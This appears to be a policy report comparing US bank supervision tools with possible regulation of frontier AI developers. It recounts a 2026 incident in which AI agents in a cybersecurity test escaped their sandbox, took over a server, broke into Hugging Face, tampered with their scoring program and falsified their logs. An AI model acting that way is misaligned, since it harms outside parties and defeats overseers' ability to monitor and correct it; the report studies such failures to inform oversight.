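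A test that requires developers to show that their risk is acceptably low would be hard to apply fairly today. Nuclear engineers can use decades of operating records to estimate how often a given reactor design will suffer core damage. Nobody can produce a comparable estimate for a frontier model, so a strict regulator might fail every developer, and a lenient one might accept almost any argument.

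### A test for AI developers

A financial test makes some sense for banks. When a bank fails, its depositors and the insurance fund lose money, so protecting the bank's finances also protects them. An AI developer can harm outsiders badly without much damage to itself. If a model broke into hospital networks and caused $500 million of damage, and Anthropic, as its developer, paid for all of it, the payment would be about a third of 1% of the cash and credit the company had available at the end of September. Under the 2026 rule, an examiner would struggle to call that material harm to the company's financial condition.

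The OCC and FDIC faced a similar problem after proposing to apply the financial test to individual bankers too. They realised that one person's misconduct can rarely do material harm to a large bank, so someone could have mishandled loans at a large bank without consequences and then done the same at a small one. The final rule therefore leaves individuals under the older standards. The agencies made no similar exception for harm to the wider financial system, although one commenter warned that a large bank could cause or spread a problem without suffering much itself.

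A replacement test could keep Horne's structure and change the victims:

*A frontier developer engages in a dangerous practice if it acts, or fails to act, in a way that a prudent developer would not, given the facts it knew or should have found out, and this conduct, if continued, creates a reasonably foreseeable risk of death, serious injury or large-scale damage to people outside the company.*

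"Reasonably foreseeable" sets a lower bar than "likely", because a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening is worth preventing. The test leaves out Horne's phrase "generally accepted standards" because frontier developers have few such standards, and common practice may itself be careless. After OpenAI's models escaped in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Under Horne's wording, a company could have defended weak containment in the summer of 2026 by pointing out that its main rival had the same problem.

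Dropping the phrase would give companies less certainty, since the regulator and the courts would at first decide what "prudent" means. Bank regulators have some of this freedom. They refused to publish a list of prudent practices and reserved the right to call a widespread practice imprudent.

### The OpenAI incident of May to July 2026

OpenAI's escaped models are a good test case because the company has published a detailed chronology. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long series of actions without step-by-step human direction. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computers whose internet access OpenAI meant to control. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

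On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found notes there and turned the server into a message board, although OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

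A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders found that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that decision when the report came out.

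The server crashed under the agents' activity on 4 July. An investigation the next day found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken full control. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

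Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 parts of its production system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. It disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its agents' connection to the breach only on 20 July, when staff investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's server.

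The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the incident in September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the brief's chronology, in which engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The brief also describes agents that tampered with the program scoring them and falsified their own activity logs. Investigators would rely heavily on logs in such a case, so an official would want a record that the agents could not edit.

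People disagree about what went wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. An official applying a conduct test could largely avoid this argument, because people decided to continue the tests after 27 June. But if the panel is right, a developer could one day follow every accepted security practice and still lose control of a model, and a test based on prudence would then be of little use.

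### When each standard would have been met

The table applies each standard to the facts that OpenAI's staff or systems had at the time. The dates are judgments, and lawyers could dispute any of them.

| Standard | Earliest date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Horne's definition (1966) | 5 July | OpenAI knew of a full compromise of its server, and more tests could expose it to abnormal losses, including legal claims |
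| *Gulf Federal* (1981) | Probably never | The tests had no reasonably direct effect on OpenAI's financial soundness |
| OCC and FDIC rule (2026) | Probably never | Material harm to OpenAI's finances was possible but not likely |
| Adequate protection | 26 May | Agents had got past a barrier that protected outsiders, so OpenAI could not show that its testing was safe |
| Replacement test | 27 June | Staff knew that agents with strong hacking abilities were moving through the network, and let the test go on |

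The two financial standards fail for the reason the hospital example suggests. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products, and its large losses had ordinary commercial causes. A bigger scandal might have frightened the investors it depends on, but in June nobody could have shown this was likely.

The case for intervening in May was weaker than it looks in hindsight. An agent that sneaks onto the internet to find a missing file has broken a rule but hurt nobody, so an order to shut down testing would have been excessive, though an order to investigate and preserve the logs would have been reasonable. By 27 June the case for stopping that particular test was good, and by 7 July, when OpenAI restarted testing two days after discovering a full compromise, it was very strong.

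These dates assume an official who knew what OpenAI knew. An outside official could have learned on 16 July that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, and on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended, that the attackers were OpenAI's models. California's SB 53 would probably not have produced an earlier warning. It makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer reportable only if there is evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

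### How bank examiners get inside information

Bank examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath without waiting for a disclosure or first suspecting anything. Regulators examine banks on site every 12 months, or every 18 months for those that qualify. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports that a new rule may move nearly 200 more banks to the longer cycle. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. The NRC likewise posts resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

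Examiners' findings can become evidence in a later case. If a bank gets a poor rating for its management and does not correct the problem, the regulator may treat that as an unsafe practice. Section 8 also lets the regulator issue a temporary order to restore a bank's records when they are so incomplete that examiners cannot determine its financial condition. The regulator does not have to prove first that anything else is wrong. A similar power over AI developers would be useful where agents have falsified the logs.

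Inspection creates a security risk because a regulator that collects secrets can leak them. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that the bank regulators said in July 2026 that they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, with on-site reviews as one alternative. Inspectors at an AI developer could likewise examine model weights on the company's own machines without taking a copy.

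### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, and cited bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a good step but argue that it leaves out three things that make bank supervision work.

If a developer pays its evaluators, it can stop paying when it dislikes their conclusions. Banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines them, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot punish an examiner by withholding them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all participating developers pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body.

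Evaluators also lack an escalation ladder, a known sequence from a question to a warning to an order. In the proposed version, a concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. On 27 June the decision to continue OpenAI's test apparently went no higher than the on-call staff. With a ladder, an evaluator who disagreed would have had somewhere to take the objection.

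Finally, embedded evaluators have no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting a supervisor block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. They admit that having the power is not enough. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

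*Who Can Say No?* compares evaluators to auditors, whose work arrives after the training run is over, but an evaluator with permanent employee-level access could follow a run while it is happening. OpenAI's problem in May and June was that different people knew different parts of what was going on. An evaluator who read both the late-May observation and the 27 June alert might have connected them before the agents reached Hugging Face. The evaluator would not need the power to stop the test if they could report to an official who had it. Anthropic's promise of such access therefore solves part of the information problem and leaves the question of authority to the government. Its weakness is that Anthropic can define the access and later withdraw it.

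### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already piloted an assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

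In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a cybersecurity blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had lasted eleven months without anyone there noticing. A regulator relying on Anthropic's own reports would not have known about the gap during that time either.

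METR's review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

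Outsiders with good access can therefore find flaws in a company's safety argument, and private material can change their view of its safeguards, but they cannot yet measure the danger with much confidence. The legal effect of such a review depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule like adequate protection, Anthropic would have to fix its argument before continuing. Under any version of the bank standard, an official could not base an order on METR's review alone, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low. The official could reasonably use the review to demand the unpublished examples and better evidence about the monitoring.

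## Ordering a practice to stop: the bank cease-and-desist order

A bank regulator with evidence of an unsafe or unsound practice can order the bank to stop it and repair the damage, however profitable the bank is. This power comes from section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818(b)). In 2018 the Federal Reserve used it to stop Wells Fargo from growing, although the bank had earned about $22 billion the year before. It kept the limit for more than seven years.

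### From notice to order

A case begins when the agency serves the bank with a notice of charges that states the facts and sets a hearing date. Under section 8, as published by the Federal Reserve, the hearing must take place 30 to 60 days later, unless the bank requests another date and the agency agrees. If the bank does not appear, the law treats it as having consented to the order. Otherwise, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision. Once the case is ready for final decision, the agency has 90 days to rule and must give findings of fact. If it finds that the bank engaged in the practice, it may issue the order, which takes effect 30 days after delivery.

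Besides banning a practice, the agency may restrict the bank's growth and activities. It may also make the bank sell a loan, cancel a contract, hire qualified staff approved by the agency, or take any other corrective step the agency considers appropriate. It can make the bank reimburse losses only if the bank unjustly enriched itself or recklessly disregarded the law or an earlier order.

A bank that fought the case has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to overturn the order. If the bank disobeys, the agency can ask a district court to enforce the order and can impose daily penalties. The Act allows up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation and $25,000 for reckless conduct that forms a pattern or causes more than a minimal loss. For knowing conduct that causes a substantial loss, the limit is $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less. Inflation adjustments have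 more than doubled the dollar limits, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $185 million a day, so even the top penalty would do little to make it obey. A court injunction would be effective because a judge can raise the fines for contempt until the company obeys, and can jail the people responsible.

The ordinary procedure is too slow for some dangers. Suppose a regulator with these powers had served a notice on OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when the company's staff found agents moving through its network and let the test continue. Unless OpenAI agreed to an earlier date, the hearing could not have begun before 27 July, two weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if the regulator had ruled on the day of the hearing, its order would not have taken effect until late August.

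### Temporary orders

Section 8(c) deals with this delay. Once an agency has served its notice of charges, it can issue a temporary order that binds the bank on delivery and can require any repair that a final order could. The bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to suspend or narrow the order, but must comply in the meantime. The order lasts until the agency drops the charges or a final order replaces it. If the bank disobeys, the agency can ask a district court for an injunction, which the court must issue if it finds a violation. A temporary order served on OpenAI on 27 June would have stopped the test that day.

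The grounds for a temporary order are narrower than those for a final one. The agency must determine that, before the case ends, the practice is likely to do at least one of the following:

- make the bank insolvent
- significantly dissipate its assets or earnings
- weaken its condition
- otherwise prejudice its depositors' interests

If Congress had copied this text and replaced "bank" with "frontier developer", a regulator still could not have used it on 27 June. OpenAI has no depositors, and nobody could have shown that day that the cybersecurity test was likely to damage the company's finances. The power would be weakest against the richest developers, which are also best able to ignore a fine.

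A temporary order for AI developers needs its own ground, such as a serious risk that the practice will injure people or damage property outside the company before the hearing ends. Replacing "depositors" with "customers" in the text would not be enough, because the agents harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. The power to make a bank restore its records would need a smaller change, to cover records of what a company's agents have done.

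### Informal steps and consent

Most supervisory criticism never leads to an order. An examiner usually raises a problem with the managers first and may then record it as a matter requiring attention. If the problem persists, the regulator can ask the directors to pass a resolution promising to fix it or to sign a memorandum of understanding. Regulators generally keep these promises confidential and cannot enforce them in court.

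The next step up is a formal agreement, which the regulator publishes. If a bank breaks the agreement, the regulator can issue a cease-and-desist order even if the underlying practice is not unsafe. An OCC list of enforcement actions (2024) includes agreements with two small banks, in Lake Jackson, Texas, and Waverly, Ohio, over problems such as poor capital planning and liquidity management. The same list includes a cease-and-desist order against TD Bank, so the agency was using both tools during the same period on problems of very different sizes.

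Banks sign most cease-and-desist orders voluntarily. In the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), Wells Fargo gave up its rights to a notice of charges, a hearing and court review, and agreed not to contest the order's validity in any other way. A bank that consents can negotiate the terms, and it avoids the expense of a public hearing at which its own employees might testify. It may not have to admit anything. TD, for example, neither admitted nor denied the findings against it. A bank also needs the same regulator's approval for later mergers and new branches, so a long fight could hurt the bank even if it won.

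When a bank consents to an order, the order takes effect on the agreed date and the bank cannot appeal it, but no court examines the evidence or the legal theory. Wells Fargo might have had a decent defence if it had fought, because *Gulf Federal* had limited unsafe practices to those with a reasonably direct effect on financial soundness, and the bank's announcement stressed that the order had nothing to do with its financial condition (Wells Fargo, 2018). The Wells Fargo order is therefore good evidence of what a closely supervised bank will accept, but weaker evidence of what a regulator could impose on a company determined to resist.

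An AI developer would have less reason than a bank to sign such an order, since it has no regulator that will be making decisions about its business for years. Anthropic agreed to conditions in June 2026, but the government was then withholding permission to sell its newest models. An official with nothing similar to offer should expect a contested hearing.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees, working under aggressive sales goals, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2016) found that the bank's sales practices were unsafe or unsound and poorly overseen. After more scandals, the Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth without controls suited to its size and had not fully fixed the problem despite earlier criticism.

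On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, $1.95 trillion in assets, according to Schroeder and LaCapra's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (2018). Four directors were to leave by the end of the year. A memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, called the action unprecedented. The bank could still accept deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), so the order was less disruptive than it sounds. To expand one business, the bank had to shrink another.

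Each quarter, the Fed checked the bank's average assets over that quarter and the one before against the cap. Averaging gave the bank some room for short-term swings but prevented it from complying by shrinking for a single day.

To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management within 60 days, get the Fed to accept them, and carry them out. An independent reviewer acceptable to the Fed then had to check the work, and the Fed had to be satisfied with the review. The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for this review. About six years after that deadline, the bank submitted the review that the Fed eventually accepted, and the Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025).

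Neither the bank nor the Fed had planned for the work to take seven years. Executives expected to finish within about a year, and Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* reports that Fed insiders had mainly wanted the bank's undivided attention. But the bank kept finding new problems. A manager looking into one customer's complaint opened a closet in a branch and found a pile of unopened deposit bags. The bank had no adequate system for making sure that staff processed them, and thousands of other procedures needed checking too. The bank and the Fed also spent months working out what "adopt and implement" meant in the order they had both signed.

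An earlier sanction had worked much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in an emergency. The Fed banned it from making certain acquisitions and setting up international units. Within months the bank submitted a new plan and won approval. The two cases suggest that a company will finish sooner if it knows exactly what it has to fix. They don't prove that narrow orders always work better, because rewriting one document is much easier than overhauling a company with more than 200,000 employees.

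### What the cap cost

Wells Fargo at first expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018. Banking Dive reports an estimate that the bank had missed $4 billion of profit by 2020, assuming its assets would otherwise have grown at the industry average. Levitt's 2025 estimate is $36 billion, assuming the bank would have kept pace with its major rivals at its own profit margins. It might have grown more slowly than them even without the order, since customers who had read about the fake accounts might have gone elsewhere. Still, *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that the rivals' assets rose by 18.5% to 141.8% while Wells Fargo's hardly changed.

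The cap's pressure on Wells Fargo varied a good deal over those years. More than five years in, chief executive Charlie Scharf said the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time because of weak loan demand and the trend in deposits, but he expected it to matter again, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

In 2020, the cap also harmed customers who had done nothing wrong. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses during the pandemic, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them before reaching its limit. On 8 April the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) excluded these loans from the cap, on condition that the bank give the processing fees from them to the Treasury or to a nonprofit that supports small businesses. The exemption came late, and according to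 Levitt, the bank had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later.

### Whether the bank's conduct improved

The bank continued to harm customers while the cap was in force. In September 2021 the OCC fined it $250 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Warren asks the Fed to break up Wells Fargo* (2021). A letter to the Fed from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2021), a long-standing critic of the bank, quotes the OCC's finding that the bank had failed to detect and prevent wrong decisions about loan modifications, which borrowers need to keep their homes. A later letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists further cases, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay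 $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and bank accounts.

Penalties often come years after the conduct, so some of these cases describe the bank as it was before 2018. Most of the evidence of improvement concerns the bank's controls. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risk, two sets of outside reviewers checked its work, and the Fed did its own assessment before lifting the cap. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after finding that the bank had shown its risk management was effective. The Fed has not published a count of harmed customers or anything else that would let an outsider compare the bank's conduct before and after.

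The cap probably sped up the repairs, since the bank could grow again only by finishing them. It did not prevent further harm in the meantime, because a bank that cannot grow can still treat its existing customers badly. A regulator that wants to stop a specific practice has to ban it as well as cap the bank's size.

### How TD Bank's cap differs

In October 2024 the OCC imposed a similar cap on TD Bank's two US banks after failures in their controls against money laundering. The limit is $434 billion, their combined size at the end of that September. Banking Dive reported total penalties of $3.09 billion from the investigations. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) measures the cap much as the Fed did but adds features that Wells Fargo's order lacked.

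The most important difference between the caps on TD and Wells Fargo is what happens when repairs are late. If TD misses its deadline, the OCC can make it shrink its assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. Wells Fargo cut back parts of its business to stay under its cap, but the Fed never lowered the cap, however late the repairs were.

TD also needs the OCC's approval to open branches or enter new markets. It needs approval for any new product until it has better procedures for judging the risks of new products, and after that only for products with a medium or high risk of money laundering. Before the bank pays a dividend, its board must certify that the repairs have enough money and staff. In unusual circumstances, a senior OCC official can suspend the cap without amending the order. A similar provision might have helped Wells Fargo's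 small-business customers in 2020.

The cap does not apply to TD Securities or to any of the group's Canadian or other global businesses, as TD Bank Group (2024) noted when it announced the settlement. TD is still making the repairs. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that the bank spent US$561 million on them this year and that its chief executive expects management to finish its part of the work in 2027.

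### A power the Federal Reserve has never used

Section 121 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does not cover AI developers, but it seems closer to what an AI regulator would need because it concerns the danger a firm poses to the country's financial system, whether or not the firm's own finances are at risk. The text in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* applies to bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and to other financial companies under the Fed's supervision.

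Under section 121, the Fed must determine that the company poses a "grave threat" to US financial stability. If two thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal financial regulators, then approve, the Fed must act. It can limit mergers, restrict products, end activities or set conditions on them. If these measures are inadequate, it must make the company sell assets. The company has 30 days after being notified to request a hearing, which must be held within another 30 days, and the Fed must decide within 60 days after that. The process can take four months, and section 121 has no equivalent of a temporary order.

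Congress did not define "grave threat". The House Committee on Financial Services' *Who Is Too Big to Fail* (2013) records a 2013 hearing at which members complained that the Fed had not explained when it would act. American Banker's *Fed Unlikely to Define Bank Breakup Authority* reports that the Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, answered that the power was for very rare cases and that a threat was more than a risk.

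The Fed has never used section 121, so companies have no earlier cases to show what would count as a grave threat, and no court has ruled on the phrase. The first official to use it would have to defend an untested standard against a very large company while persuading several other agencies to vote for the action. These difficulties probably help explain why the Fed chose section 8(b) for Wells Fargo. Duke University's *Using Living Wills to Break up Big Banks* (2016) also says nobody would argue that the bank's fraud had threatened the country's financial stability.

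An unused power can still improve companies' behavior if they fear it. But they will fear it only if they believe the regulator might use it, and the Fed has been reluctant to use other drastic powers too. The Fed can revoke a company's status as a financial holding company, which forces the company to give up either its banks or its other businesses. American Banker's *Fed should force Wells Fargo into being a simpler bank* noted that the Fed had never publicly done so. In 2021, Warren asked the Fed to use that power on Wells Fargo, and it declined.

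A law for AI developers that allowed intervention only for a "grave threat to public safety" could have the same problem. Officials would probably wait for overwhelming evidence, which might arrive only after an accident. They need smaller measures they can use regularly, with drastic ones in reserve.

### What a growth cap would limit at an AI developer

A cap puts pressure on a wealthy company that a single fine does not, because its cost grows with every month of delay. An AI regulator would have to cap something more closely tied to the danger than total assets. Anthropic's share sale, for example, added about $81 billion to its assets without making any of its models more dangerous.

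**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for the main part of training is six times the number of weights the model uses at each step, times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model that uses one trillion weights at each step and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. An inspector could check the company's figure against its hardware. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cap could forbid any training run that uses more compute than the company's largest run before the order.

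A training cap would need to apply to each run. If it applied to an average over two quarters, as Wells Fargo's asset cap did, a developer could do one enormous run and then leave its chips idle. A bank that exceeds its cap can sell some loans to get back under it, but a developer that exceeds a training cap already has the new model, so the regulator would have to make the developer delete the weights.

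A company could get around such a cap by stopping just below the limit and later continuing from the saved weights as a supposedly new project, so the rule should count all the computing behind a model, including any earlier model it started from. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the company strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts, is harder to police. Generating those attempts looks much like serving customers, and a company could record it that way. Better training methods also weaken a fixed cap, since they produce a stronger model from the same computing. Wells Fargo's cap instead became tighter over time, because inflation made $1.95 trillion worth less each year.

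A regulator could limit how many agents a developer runs inside the company, or how much computing power they use. Either number would be only a rough measure of risk, since a thousand agents correcting spelling are safer than one searching for ways into a power company's network. Limiting a particular activity would be better, for example by capping the number of agents working on cybersecurity tests at any time.

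The count has to include every agent doing the restricted work, whatever the company thinks its sandbox allows. Counting only agents with permission to reach the internet or other sensitive systems would have missed the problem at OpenAI, because the agents that escaped had no such permission. The count also has to include helpers that an agent starts by itself, or a developer could report one agent that runs fifty others. A company could keep agents out of the count by moving the work to a contractor or describing it as product testing. Inspectors would need usage records from the computers themselves.

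Of the three limits, this one would have been the most useful in June 2026. An order reducing the number of agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests to zero would have stopped the activity that led to the break-in without noticeably affecting ChatGPT's users.

**New releases.** Under an order modeled on TD's, the developer would need approval before releasing a new product, and later perhaps only before releasing a risky one. Releases are the easiest of the three to observe, since customers can see what is on sale. Deciding what counts as new is harder. A company could replace the model behind an existing product without changing the name, or give an old model new tools. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model with different safeguards, so a rule that counted only new weights would treat them as one product. The definition should cover any substantial change to a model's abilities or safeguards,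 or to who can use it, including through private previews for selected partners.

A limit on releases reduces the company's revenue but does not restrict training or internal testing. One of the models that escaped at OpenAI was unreleased. Worse, a developer that cannot sell its strongest model may use more of its computing power to run that model internally, where outsiders know least about it.

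All of these limits would need to cover the whole corporate group. The Fed placed Wells Fargo's cap on the parent company, so it covered the subsidiaries too, while TD's businesses outside its two US banks could still grow. If an order applied to xAI but not to its owner, SpaceX, the group could move a training run to another subsidiary. An order should name the parent company, and work that any affiliate or contractor does for it should count towards the limits, including work in foreign data centres.

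## Setting triggers in advance: prompt corrective action

A cease-and-desist order stops a dangerous practice only if a regulator decides to issue one, and regulators often hesitate. In 1991 Congress tried to solve this problem for US banks with prompt corrective action, which requires specific measures when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Two waves of bank failures since then have shown that this trigger is weak because capital tends to fall late in a bank's decline.

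### Why Congress limited supervisors' discretion

In the 1980s, savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers, failed in large numbers, and many banks followed. The failures cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

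Supervisors could have acted sooner, but many let weak institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. An official who closes a bank has to answer for the damage immediately, while one who waits may leave the problem to a successor. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank also have good reason to gamble, because they keep any winnings and the insurance fund pays most of the losses. Politicians sometimes added to the pressure to wait. In 1987 five senators met with regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings, a California association whose owner had raised money for their campaigns. The regulators left it open until 1989, and its failure cost the government about $3 billion.

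GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards and concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures with 37 of them. The three federal agencies had wide discretion, and all preferred to work informally with bankers. In about half the cases, this approach neither raised capital nor solved the underlying problem. When regulators did use their strongest powers, the bank's condition usually improved. Congress passed prompt corrective action that December.

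### The five capital categories

A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets. For most of the ratios, regulators weight the assets by risk, so that a Treasury bond counts at 0 percent of its value and an ordinary business loan at 100 percent. Common equity tier 1 consists mainly of common stock and retained profits. Tier 1 adds some preferred stock, and total capital adds items such as subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other creditors. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by average total assets, without risk weighting.

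The thresholds below apply to national banks and come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, as of July 2026. A bank that misses any one of the minimums for being well or adequately capitalized falls into a lower category.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
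| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The measures are in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital, generally within 45 days. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally cannot grow, buy other companies, open branches or enter new lines of business.

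If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, or does not submit or carry out an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure. It can make the bank sell shares, shrink, give up a risky activity, elect a new board or dismiss executives. Senior executives cannot receive a bonus or a raise without the regulator's approval.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds it up, or a conservator. The regulator may do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative would work better. That exception expires after another 90 days unless it is renewed. If the bank has not recovered after about a year, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank is improving and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

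A bank's conduct plays only a small part in prompt corrective action. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a regulator can treat a bank that engages in unsafe practices as one capital category lower, though never as critically undercapitalized. A reckless bank with plenty of capital can therefore drop only to "adequately capitalized", a category with almost no statutory requirements.

### A bank falling through the categories

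A hypothetical bank has $1 billion in assets, or $700 million after risk weighting. It has $60 million of common equity and $12 million of subordinated debt that counts towards total capital. Its total capital ratio is 10.3% and its leverage ratio is 6%, so it is well capitalized. Then its business borrowers start to default, and each loss reduces its equity and its assets by the same amount.

After $12 million of losses, the total capital ratio is 8.7% and the bank is adequately capitalized. At $22 million the ratio is 7.4%, and the bank has 45 days to write a plan. At $34 million it is 5.7%, and the regulator has to choose a stronger measure, perhaps a forced sale of shares. At $42 million the bank has $18 million of equity left against $958 million of assets, or 1.9%. If the bank reaches this point on 1 March, the regulator must put it into receivership or conservatorship by 30 May, unless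 the regulator can justify an alternative.

On paper, the bank still owns $18 million more than it owes. Prompt corrective action therefore normally requires the government to take over a bank while it is still solvent on its books.

### What happened after 2008

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. Only about 30 were open, adequately capitalized and off the regulators' list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into those categories.

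The median loss on the 270 failures that went through the process was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that skipped it. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action lowered losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. A 27.7% loss on the imaginary bank would be about $265 million, even though its books showed $18 million of equity. Banks often recognise bad loans late, so much of the money is gone by the time the capital ratio falls.

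These results probably understate the rule's value. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, and a bank that survived for this reason would not be among the 569. Officials also said that the 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids.

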